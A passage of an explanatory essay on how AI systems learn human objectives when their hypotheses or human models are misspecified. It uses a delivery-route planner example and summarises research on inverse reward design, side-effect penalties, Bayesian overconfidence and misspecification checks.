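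Each time she chooses the ring road, by contrast, the odds on the catch-all fall by a factor of 2.4, even if she chose it because it is quiet. After ten such nights the odds are about 1 in 630,000, and she would have to request the estate twelve times, instead of four, to make the catch-all the likelier explanation. A month of ordinary deliveries would almost disable the alarm.

Even when the alarm works, the planner can't use the catch-all to work out which route the owner would like, because the catch-all assigns no scores to the routes. It can only give the planner a reason to stop and ask her.

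### Reading the stated objective as evidence

Designers usually write an objective with certain situations in mind and check that it works there. The objective is good evidence of what they want in those situations but may be no evidence of what they want in others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based a method called inverse reward design on this observation. The robot treats the objective it was given as evidence about the true one, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's behaviour as evidence about what that person wants.

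Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote down, and let w be one hypothesis about the true weights. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each attribute that a robot following w̃ would produce in the training environment. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

A designer whose true weights are w is more likely to write w̃ if a robot following w̃ in training would score well under w. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. If β is zero, the stated weights carry no information about the true ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each w given w̃.

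Suppose the designer tested the van's route planner only on daytime routes that were all equally loud. The planner would have chosen the same roads whether or not its objective counted noise, so the stated objective is equally good evidence that noise matters and that it doesn't. On its first night run, the planner should still consider it possible that noise matters, even though the designer never mentioned it.

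Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland, where a robot had to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps also contained 5 per cent lava, which the designer had not considered. In one simple version, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. A robot that followed the stated objective literally could drive through the lava, because the objective didn't penalise it. A robot using inverse reward design treated the effect of lava as uncertain, because the training map had contained none, and went round it.

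In another simple version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to the first sensor and like grass to the second. The literal robot could go to the lava if its objective relied on the first sensor, while the other robot went to the target that both sensors agreed on.

The hardest version of the experiment had no lava indicator. The robot saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The experimenters took 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target and fitted a reward of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Because the samples included no lava, the fitted reward gave lava an arbitrary score. The robot using inverse reward design still avoided lava, because many objectives that fitted the training map would have penalised those unfamiliar numbers.

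All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward used only the labels. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The labels left out differences that the robot could have used to detect the danger, just as the planner's simplified model left out the bedroom windows.

The robot stayed out of the lava by drawing a sample of plausible objectives and planning for the worst of them. Maximising the average over the objectives it inferred would not have kept it out. Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, because the zero on a reward scale is arbitrary. If staying put counts as zero under every objective, the robot moves only when moving looks better than staying put under all of them. In this experiment the best reference point was the average amount of each attribute in training,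 which made the robot fall back on what it would have done in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best reference point to vary with the situation.

The drawback of this caution is that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The calculation is also difficult, because to judge one hypothesis exactly, the robot must consider every objective the designer could have written and work out how a robot would behave under each. The experimenters therefore had to approximate.

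The method still needs a hypothesis space that contains the true objective or something close to it. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what the designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, likewise requires a prior over true objectives and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. The robot must also be able to sense the differences that matter. Lava produced unusual readings, but a planner with no data on noise or houses gets the same readings on a loud street as on a quiet one.

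### Penalising side effects

A penalty for side effects subtracts points whenever the system changes the world. It is meant to protect things even when the designer doesn't know whether anyone values them. One version measures how far each listed attribute has moved from its starting level. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed another version, relative reachability, in 2018. It penalises actions that make states of the world harder to reach than if the system had done nothing. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

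Neither version would do much for the sleeping neighbours. The first catches noise only if noise is on the list, and the original problem was that it wasn't. The second is good at catching permanent damage, but the street is quiet again once the van has passed, so the noise makes almost no state harder to reach.

Penalties can also prevent changes that people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the worker and the vase, but now the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Nobody cares about the vase any more, but a rule to minimise impact still protects it. A designer can reduce the penalty, but a penalty small enough for the emergency may be too small for an ordinary day.

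### Learning from the world as it stands

To penalise only the unwanted changes, a system needs evidence about what people want. Shah and colleagues look for it in the state of the world when the system starts work, which reflects people's preferences because they have already been acting in it. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell uses the same idea to explain why leaving things alone is usually good.

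If someone has been walking around a room and the vase in the middle is still intact, they have probably been taking care not to break it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet. A robot that never saw anyone avoid the carpet can still infer that people did, and that it should too.

For each objective Alice might have, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have ended in the state the robot sees, assuming that Alice was noisily rational. It then looks for the objective that makes this state most probable, taking the objective's prior into account. The robot maximises a weighted sum of that objective and the one it was given.

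Shah and colleagues compared this with three other approaches in small grid worlds, where the objective given to the robot usually left out something Alice cared about.

| Task | Stated objective only | Penalty for changed attributes | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
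| Collect apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use a battery to keep a train running, when told to | Succeeds | Depends on size of penalty | Depends on size of penalty | Succeeds |
| Use a battery to keep a train running, when not told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train task, the penalty for changed attributes made the robot break the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the battery tasks, both penalties counted using up a battery as damage. Because one battery was gone and the train was still running, the inference method inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because the evidence barely distinguished the two explanations. That mistake did no harm here, but a robot told to look after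 her spare batteries might throw them away.

The last task shows a limit of the method. Alice would never have gone near the distant vase on the way to her goal, so the robot could infer nothing from the vase being intact, and it walked through it. Strangely, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it inferred that she had avoided breaking it. This was luck in a sense, because the real Alice never had to avoid it.

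The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because a step or two could serve many goals. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice wants it unbroken. But it underestimates how much she wants apples, because someone keen on apples would have picked more than two in that time.

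These experiments relied on exact knowledge of how the grid world worked and a hand-written list of attributes, so the method can't yet supply an attribute that the designer forgot. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written list with learned features and trained models to run human actions backwards. In simulated physical environments, the algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single state of someone performing it. That is a big step up from grid worlds, but it is easier to check whether an algorithm has copied a skill than whether it has found everything the performer was careful not to disturb.

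The inferred objective also tends to favour keeping things as they are, while the stated one usually requires a change. Shah and colleagues balanced the two with a weight tuned for these tasks. The delivery planner would also face the older ambiguity. Fresh tyre marks on the ring road and none outside the houses suggest that somebody avoided the houses, but they are equally consistent with an owner who was avoiding the toll.

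### Adding attributes during use

Russell proposes that the system should expect its list of attributes to be incomplete. Its initial uncertainty should allow for "an unbounded number of unknown attributes". When Harriet makes a choice that none of the known attributes can explain, Robbie should infer that an unknown one affected her choice and try to work out what it is. In 2019, Russell knew of no working examples, though he thought the general idea fitted thinking about machine learning at the time. In his notes, he cites research on learning with infinitely many irrelevant attributes.

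For the delivery planner, the owner's request for the industrial estate would be such a choice. The planner could compare the routes in other respects, ask her about them, and add noise to its list.

The planner would then have to assign some probability to noise. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for people who become aware of a new possibility. They should take probability from the old possibilities in a way that preserves the ratios between them. After one choice of the ring road, the planner had 80 per cent on cost and 20 per cent on speed. Under this rule, it should still consider cost four times as likely as speed after adding noise. The rule doesn't determine how much probability noise should get.

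The planner can work that out by going back over the evidence. If noise had been on the list from the start, with a third of the probability, the same choice would have left 44 per cent on cost, 11 per cent on speed and 44 per cent on noise. But the planner can do this only if it recorded how loud the routes were, as well as their prices and times, or can find out later.

The proposal also depends on people making choices that the system can't explain. The owner's ring-road choices look like thrift, so they would never prompt the planner to look for another attribute. Even her request for the estate might look like a mistake. And if an attribute has never varied, like the colour of the sky, the first choice the system can't explain may be a complaint made after the system has changed that attribute.

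## Learning from behaviour, and how the evidence can lead to false certainty

Each time the owner of the delivery firm takes the ring road for the sake of quiet, the planner becomes more certain that she cares about cost. More data corrects errors caused by chance, such as an unusual first week, but it doesn't correct an error in the system's assumptions, and it can make the system almost certain of a wrong answer.

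### Twenty nights of choices

Suppose the owner chooses the route herself on 20 nights, taking the ring road on 14 and the toll road on six. The planner starts with equal probabilities that she cares about cost and that she cares about speed. As before, it assumes that an owner takes the ring road with probability 0.8 if she cares about cost and 0.2 if she cares about speed.

Each night on the ring road multiplies the odds of cost against speed by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each night on the toll road divides them by 4. After 20 nights the odds are

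4¹⁴ ÷ 4⁶ = 4⁸ = 65,536 to 1

The planner is now more than 99.99 per cent sure that she cares about cost, although what she wants is quiet.

The exponent is the difference between the two counts, so a long record can produce enormous odds from a weak pattern. An owner who took the ring road on 110 nights out of 200 would be close to choosing at random, and neither hypothesis would describe her well. The odds for cost would still be 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the odds can be this high even when all of them are bad.

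### Why the closest hypothesis wins

Statisticians can work out in advance which hypothesis will win. They measure how badly a hypothesis predicts by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Let p₀(x) be the true probability of outcome x, and let p(x) be the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The divergence is

D = Σ p₀(x) ln(p₀(x)/p(x))

D is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and it grows as the predictions get worse. If the owner takes the ring road 70 per cent of the time in the long run, D is 0.028 for cost and 0.583 for speed. The natural logarithm of the odds grows each night by the difference, about 0.555 on average. Over 20 nights that adds up to 11.09, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by 65,536.

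Robert Berk published an early theorem about this in 1966. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version for very large sets of hypotheses. It assumes that the observations are independent and all come from one true distribution, which may lie outside the set. The posterior then concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, as long as the prior puts enough probability near that hypothesis and the set is not too complex. This holds even when that divergence is large, provided it is finite.

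A hypothesis can also be accurate on ordinary data but far from the truth in the cases that matter. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider a learner that assumes its data follow a bell curve. With enough data, it finds the bell curve with the correct average and spread, whatever the real distribution is. But it can underestimate the chance of an event six standard deviations from the average by a factor of about 14 million. Owhadi and colleagues admit that this case is almost perversely extreme, since a moderate amount of data would reveal that the distribution was nothing like a bell curve. They worry more about distributions that look like a bell curve in the middle but produce extreme events more often.

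The delivery planner has a similar problem. It becomes certain on nights when the toll applies, but its mistake does the most harm in the month without a toll, which is not in its data.

Misspecification is sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian learner fitting a curve can find the right one even if it wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Misspecification is also common. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, point out that language models keep improving as they get larger and train on more data. They take this as a sign that the process that produces the text is more complex than the models.

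### What happens when the true objective is on the list

Suppose the designer adds a preference for quiet to the planner's hypotheses. The ring road was the quieter route on 15 of the 20 nights, and the owner took it on 14 of those. On the other five nights, roadworks diverted ring-road traffic through a housing estate, and she took the toll road each time because it was quieter. So she chose the quieter route on 19 of the 20 nights.

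If the quiet hypothesis predicts that she will take the quieter route with probability 0.95, the probability of her 20 choices is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.019. Under the cost hypothesis it is 0.8¹⁴ × 0.2⁶, or about 0.0000028. Her choices therefore favour quiet over cost by a factor of about 6,700. The planner's conclusion depends on the prior it gave to quiet, with the rest split equally between cost and speed.

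| Prior probability of quiet | After 20 nights | After 40 such nights |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Zero |
| One in a million | 1.3% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 99.3% | More than 99.99% |

The first row shows the reason for Cromwell's rule. In the second row the planner eventually learns the true objective, but after 20 nights it is still nearly 99 per cent sure that the objective is cost. Giving the true objective a tiny prior probability keeps it possible but does not make the planner cautious in the meantime.

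If the planner instead has no record of how loud each route was each night, and assumes that the ring road is always quieter, the five nights of roadworks look like nights when the owner chose the noisier route. The probability of her choices under quiet then becomes 0.95¹⁴ × 0.05⁶, about 370 times smaller than under cost. A prior of 1 per cent on quiet falls to about one in 18,000, even though quiet is the true objective and the planner has considered it from the start.

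### When even the closest hypothesis loses

In all these cases, the planner ends up with whichever hypothesis predicts best, given its data and enough time. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct a problem in which a Bayesian learner fails to find the best-predicting hypothesis, however much data it has.

The learner has to sort cases into two classes and has an infinite list of rules to choose from. One good rule is wrong 20 per cent of the time. All the others are bad, and their error rate can be as high as about 36 per cent. At an error rate of 35 per cent, for example, the bad rules all get the easy 30 per cent of cases right, and each in effect classifies the hard 70 per cent by coin toss.

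After 100 cases, about 70 of them hard, any particular bad rule has a one in 2⁷⁰ chance of having been right every time. But the list is infinite, so one of roughly the first 2⁷⁰ bad rules will probably have a perfect record. The prior falls slowly enough along the list to give this lucky rule a prior probability of about one in 2⁷⁰. The good rule has a much higher prior, but it has made about 20 mistakes, and it gives the classes that occurred a probability of only about one in 2⁷². Leaving out some smaller terms, the lucky rule therefore ends up with a higher posterior probability than the good one. With more data the gap widens and other lucky rules replace this one, so the learner keeps making mistakes about 35 per cent of the time.

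This result doesn't contradict the theorems about the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford explain that those theorems usually require the set of hypotheses either to be fairly simple or to contain every average of its members, and their set meets neither condition. A planner with three hypotheses can't fail in this way. The result matters more for designers who respond to missing attributes by adding hypotheses without limit, because some of the extra hypotheses will fit the data by luck. Grünwald and Langford also concede that their method of turning yes-or-no rules into probabilities was mainly used for classifiers with numerical outputs.

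### Mistaking errors for preferences

The planner assumes that the owner makes mistakes at random and at a fixed rate. But people's mistakes often follow patterns, and a learner that doesn't account for these patterns can misinterpret them as preferences.

In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who goes to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people have full information would infer that the person wanted something else, such as a walk. It might also infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords intends to keep resetting them.

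Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing. One learner assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After observing her relax for six days, it was very confident that she did not care about the task, and it would have stayed that confident if the record had ended there. When she finished the task on the ninth day, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned almost to where it had started.

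Another learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, including the unpleasantness of starting work. It never became confident that Alice didn't care.

A system can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about their objective. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that accounts for the goal could predict all 100, but small errors in its model of the plan could make it less accurate than the first system.

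*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that assumed the person was noisily rational. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, the person could see only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward because a larger, more distant one was out of sight. The learner that assumed noisy rationality concluded that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one.

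### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

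The same mistake could quickly mislead the delivery planner. Suppose the owner did care about speed, but the van's toll tag was broken, so she had to take the ring road for ten nights in a row. If the planner took the broken tag into account, it would learn nothing from those nights, because she would have taken the ring road whatever she wanted. If it assumed both roads were open to her, the odds it gives to cost over speed would rise to 4¹⁰, or more than a million to one.

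Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in small grid worlds, where a simulated person showed a robot the best route they could. The true objective penalised lava and long routes. The robot's mistake about the person's options usually didn't affect how well it later behaved, and some mistakes slightly improved its behaviour on average.

The worst results came when the robot's list of the person's options included the best route, which the person couldn't take, and left out other routes that the person could take. The person then chose the best of the bad routes available, which could be the worst route on the robot's list. In one case the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of the truth. The average loss from this kind of mismatch was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included everything the person could do.

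In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The robot treated the goal as one attribute among several, so it assumed that the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but stopped elsewhere. As a result, it learned a very inaccurate objective. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards a long list of options, because this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely.

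### How far a small error can spread

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct objective. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this is not guaranteed in general. Their result covers any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the objective, including the usual models of noisy rationality. With such a model, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead the system to infer an objective that is almost the reverse of the true one.

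The simplest case is a person who hardly cares. An owner who very slightly prefers low cost might take the ring road 51 per cent of the time, and one who very slightly prefers speed might take it 49 per cent. An error of two percentage points is enough to mistake one owner for the other, although they want opposite things.

Skalse and Abate find similar trouble with the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward for each step they must wait. An objective might award a bonus for arriving at a place and deduct it for leaving. At one discount rate the bonus and deduction cancel, so they have no effect on behaviour and a learner can't tell whether they exist. At a slightly different rate they no longer cancel, and if the bonus is large enough, the remainder outweighs everything else in the objective. A small error in the learner's assumed discount rate can therefore leave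 it with an objective almost unrelated to the true one. Small errors about how actions change the world can have the same effect.

By contrast, a learner can have the wrong noise level and still rank courses of action correctly. In the delivery example, if the planner assumes that the owner picks the route that suits her objective nine times in ten, the odds in favour of cost after 20 nights are 9⁸, or about 43 million to one. If it assumes six times in ten, they are 1.5⁸, or about 26 to one. The planner favours cost in both cases, but with very different confidence. An error about noise can therefore matter a great deal for a system that stops deferring once it is sure enough.

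These theorems describe the worst case, which Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) argue is unlikely in practice in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also prove that a tiny error in the model of a person can lead to a huge error in the objective. But their proof relies on a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and they consider that case contrived.

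Hong and colleagues then add an assumption called log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of something has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the learned objective is at most a constant times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, so a better model gives a tighter limit on the error. They found a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails, but they expect many natural biases to satisfy it.

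They also tested the idea with data from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner first modelled them as near-perfect players, and the experimenters gradually replaced this model with one based on how the ten people really played. The error in the learned objective fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small modelling error could cause a disaster.

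This is encouraging, but the learner only had to find one number, the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one objective fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues' measure of distance can count two objectives as close even if they rank every course of action in opposite orders. Better models of people probably help when the learner already knows what kind of thing it is looking for. The experiments give much less support for the idea that they help when the learner has to discover which of many attributes matter.

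### Questions that behaviour can't settle

In cases of false certainty, one hypothesis predicts better than its rivals and gradually gains all the probability. Sometimes, though, several hypotheses predict equally well, and no amount of the same kind of data can separate them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats this ambiguity as a separate problem from misspecification. It can occur even if the learner's model of the person is perfect.

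Behaviour can't reveal the scale of an objective's scores, but this ambiguity is harmless because doubling every score changes no decision. Other ambiguity goes away when circumstances change. If the ring road is both cheaper and quieter than the toll road every night, the planner can't tell whether the owner chooses it for cost or for quiet. If the owner still takes the ring road when the toll road is free, the planner can tell that quiet matters.

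Mistakes can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. If the owner always took the best route, her choices would show which route was best but not how she ranked the others. If she sometimes makes mistakes, and makes serious ones less often, the frequency of each mistake gives information about the rest of her ranking.

Behaviour is even more ambiguous when the learner doesn't know how the person turns wants into choices. For example, more than one explanation fits an owner who takes the cheap ring road four nights in five.

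| What she wants | How she chooses | Probability of the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Usually picks the route that suits her | 0.8 |
| High cost | Usually picks the route that doesn't suit her | 0.8 |
| Nothing in particular | Usually follows a habit | 0.8 |

Each night's choice is equally probable under all three, so the odds between them never change. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that for any behaviour and any objective, some way of choosing leads from the objective to the behaviour. The proof is very short, because one can always suppose that the person would behave that way whatever they wanted.

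Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner can't rule out the second and third explanations, silly as they seem, by preferring simple ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the objective and the way of choosing. A program for "she wants nothing and just behaves like this" needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account will usually be longer, because it has to describe her real wants and all her biases. Reversing it, so that she wants the opposite and is bad at getting it, adds almost nothing to its length.

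The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim only that the result holds for reasonable languages, a term nobody has managed to define precisely. They conclude that a learner needs some assumptions about people it can't get from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Watching the owner in more situations wouldn't replace these assumptions, because someone who wants high cost and reliably fails to get it behaves just like someone who wants low cost and succeeds.

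A learner that recognises an ambiguity can and should remain unsure. But many inverse reinforcement learning programs return only the objective that fits best, because this is easier to compute on a large scale than a probability for every possible objective. If several objectives fit equally well, such a program picks one, and whoever uses the result may never learn about the others.

### Evidence that never arrives

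A system's own actions can also prevent it from getting the evidence that would correct it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows an extreme case of this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives each a nonzero probability, so it obeys Cromwell's rule. It takes the action with the highest expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

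Leike and Hutter choose any computable rule for acting, however bad, and build what they call a dogmatic prior around it. This prior gives most of its probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives it zero reward forever once it breaks the rule. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that it is in this environment. Breaking the rule can earn it at most about 0.01 on average, so it will follow the rule as long as it expects to get more than that by doing so. While it follows the rule, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no penalty for breaking it, so it stays 99 per cent sure that the penalty exists.

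Leike and Hutter designed this prior to make the agent fail, and nobody would choose it for a practical system. But it shows that giving every possibility some probability is not enough if the agent never does anything that could distinguish between them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes dogmatic priors as a way for AIXI to fail, and notes that extra exploration can reduce the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. For the delivery planner, this might mean occasionally sending the van past the sleeping neighbours to find out whether they mind.

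The planner can get stuck even without a dogmatic prior, because it learns only on nights when the owner chooses the route. Suppose it gave quiet a prior probability of one in a million. After 20 nights it is 98.7 per cent sure that she cares about cost. If it treats that as enough and starts choosing every route itself, it sees no more of her choices, and quiet stays at 1.3 per cent. About ten more nights of her choices would have made quiet the more likely objective.

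## Checking the system's assumptions before trusting its confidence

After 20 nights of the owner's choices, the delivery planner put the probability that she cared about cost at more than 99.99 per cent. That figure only compares cost with speed, so it doesn't show that cost explains her choices well. To check that, the planner or its designers have to compare the choices the cost hypothesis predicts with the ones she made.

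### Counting the owner's choices

If the owner cares about cost and picks the wrong route one night in five, she should take the ring road on about 16 nights in 20. She took it on 14. Chance alone would produce 14 or fewer about 20 per cent of the time, so the count is no reason for suspicion. The odds that she cares about cost rather than speed are now 65,536 to 1.

Now suppose she continues this way and takes the ring road on 140 nights out of 200. The cost hypothesis predicts 160, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 5.7. The count is 3.5 standard deviations below the prediction, and a count that low would occur about one time in 2,000 if the hypothesis were right. Meanwhile, the odds of cost against speed have risen to 4⁸⁰, or about 10⁴⁸ to 1.

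The warning comes late because the misfit grows much more slowly than the odds. After n nights, the shortfall averages 0.1n with a standard deviation of 0.4√n, so the average shortfall takes 64 nights to reach two standard deviations. A planner that stopped consulting the owner once it was 99.9 per cent sure would typically have stopped within two weeks.

Looking at which predictions failed can reveal the problem sooner. The owner took the toll road on all five nights of roadworks, which an owner who cared about cost would do one time in 3,125. But the planner can notice this only if it recorded the roadworks and somebody thought to examine those nights separately. A program that tries thousands of ways to group the nights will find some groups that look just as odd by chance.

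A planner with no record of noise or roadworks can still detect from the 200 nights that something is wrong, but it can't identify the cause. Its records show no other difference between the nights when she took the toll road and the rest. Nights when the ring road was closed, or when somebody else chose the route, would have lowered the ring road count in the same way. The planner could also remove the misfit by assuming that she errs three nights in ten instead of two. The cost hypothesis would still be wrong, but it would then predict exactly 140 nights on the ring road.

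### A trial period of obedience

Some checks look at individual orders instead of totals. Milli and colleagues, whose simulated robots did badly when their lists of attributes were incomplete, had the robot obey every order during a burn-in period, which lasted ten orders in their test. For each order separately, the robot finds the weights that would make that order most probable, then checks whether the ordered action scores best under those weights. If the check fails for more than a small share of the orders, the robot keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate of what the person wants.

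The check works because a robot that estimates weights this way can match any single order, as long as some set of weights makes the ordered action best. With ten attributes and ten actions, nearly every action is best under some weights. If the robot's list contains only one attribute, only the actions with the most and the least of it can be best, so an order to take any of the other eight is evidence that the list is wrong.

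Robots with this check produced more value than robots without it when attributes were missing, and did equally well when none were. But the check depends on this way of estimating the weights. Milli and colleagues knew of no equally simple test for a robot that averages over its whole posterior, which is the best policy when all the assumptions are correct.

The delivery planner would probably pass this check. On a night when the owner can choose only between the ring road and the toll road, cost explains choosing the ring road and speed explains choosing the toll road, so each order makes sense on its own, although neither hypothesis fits the whole record. A request for the industrial estate, which neither hypothesis favours, would count against the list of hypotheses. One such request in ten nights would give a score of 90 per cent, and the planner's response would depend on the threshold.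 The owner might also have no reason to request the estate during the trial period.

### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

A person can also correct a robot by pushing it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's hypotheses about what the person wants include the cup's height above the table but not its distance from her. If she pushes the arm away from her body, the cup may also move a little closer to the table, and an ordinary learning method would infer that she wants it lower.

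Their method considers whether she would have pushed that way if she had wanted the cup lower. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the listed attributes by the same amount and compares it with the real one:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, measured by the torques on the arm's joints, u\* is the gentlest push with the same effect on the listed attributes, and k is the number of joints (seven). Suppose she pushes with a strength of 3.1 when 3 would have lowered the cup as much. Then β̂ is about 5.7, and she probably meant to lower it. If she used a strength of 5 instead, β̂ is about 0.2, and most of her effort went into something outside the listed attributes.

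Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm once as it followed a fixed path, to find out which values of β̂ to expect. Each person tried to change the cup's height, its tilt or its distance from the person. The researchers then calculated β̂ for the same pushes with different attributes on the robot's list. On average, β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the attribute the person was trying to change. Pushes meant to change unlisted attributes still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would often have learned something false.

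With these data, the robot can turn β̂ into a probability that a push concerns something on its list. The higher this probability, the more the robot learns from the push, and if it is sure the push concerns something else, it learns nothing.

Twelve people then tried this method and the ordinary one on the arm. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the relevant attribute was on the robot's list in one task and missing in the other. The new method brought the robot significantly closer to the path participants were trying to teach when the attribute was missing, but there was no significant difference between the methods when it was on the list. In a survey, participants reported fewer unwanted changes to the robot's behaviour with the new method, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task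 or understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, because ignoring a push about tilt doesn't add tilt to the robot's list.

The study was small. Its participants were aged 18 to 30, ten of them had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which path to teach. The results show that the method can prevent some false learning in simple tasks with few attributes.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to whole demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The robot infers the person's error rate together with the objective. If the person's actions look almost random under every objective, the robot's list of objectives is probably missing something. A high error rate is therefore a warning about the model, whereas the delivery planner's mistake stayed hidden because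 the planner attributed the errors to its owner.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses were based on efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Was it on the list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
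| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear objective, with low confidence |
| Keep the cup away from their body, from another starting point | No | For some demonstrations no clear objective, for others "avoid the laptop" with high confidence |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from a single demonstration, but the right objective from all 12 |

The change of starting point matters most for the delivery planner. When some people moved the cup away from their body, their path also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently but wrongly concluded that avoiding the laptop was their goal. The ring road misleads the planner in the same way because it is both cheap and quiet. Demonstrations that ignored the laptop exposed the robot's mistake, and the nights of roadworks can expose the planner's.

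The check can also raise a false alarm. In the robot's model, anyone who wanted the cup near the table would lower it at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so good demonstrations looked careless. Adding hypotheses makes the check more likely to miss a real problem, because some hypothesis will then explain almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues expect that it takes a lot of varied input to show that no hypothesis explains all of it.

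They suggest several ways for the robot to respond to low confidence, such as stopping to ask for clarification or, in some settings, dismissing the correction and carrying on with its task. Dismissing the correction would be wrong for the delivery planner, because it would then ignore the owner just when she asked for the industrial estate. The planner could instead follow her order without learning from it, by sending the van through the estate that night and leaving its probabilities unchanged.

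### Finding the attributes that people neglected

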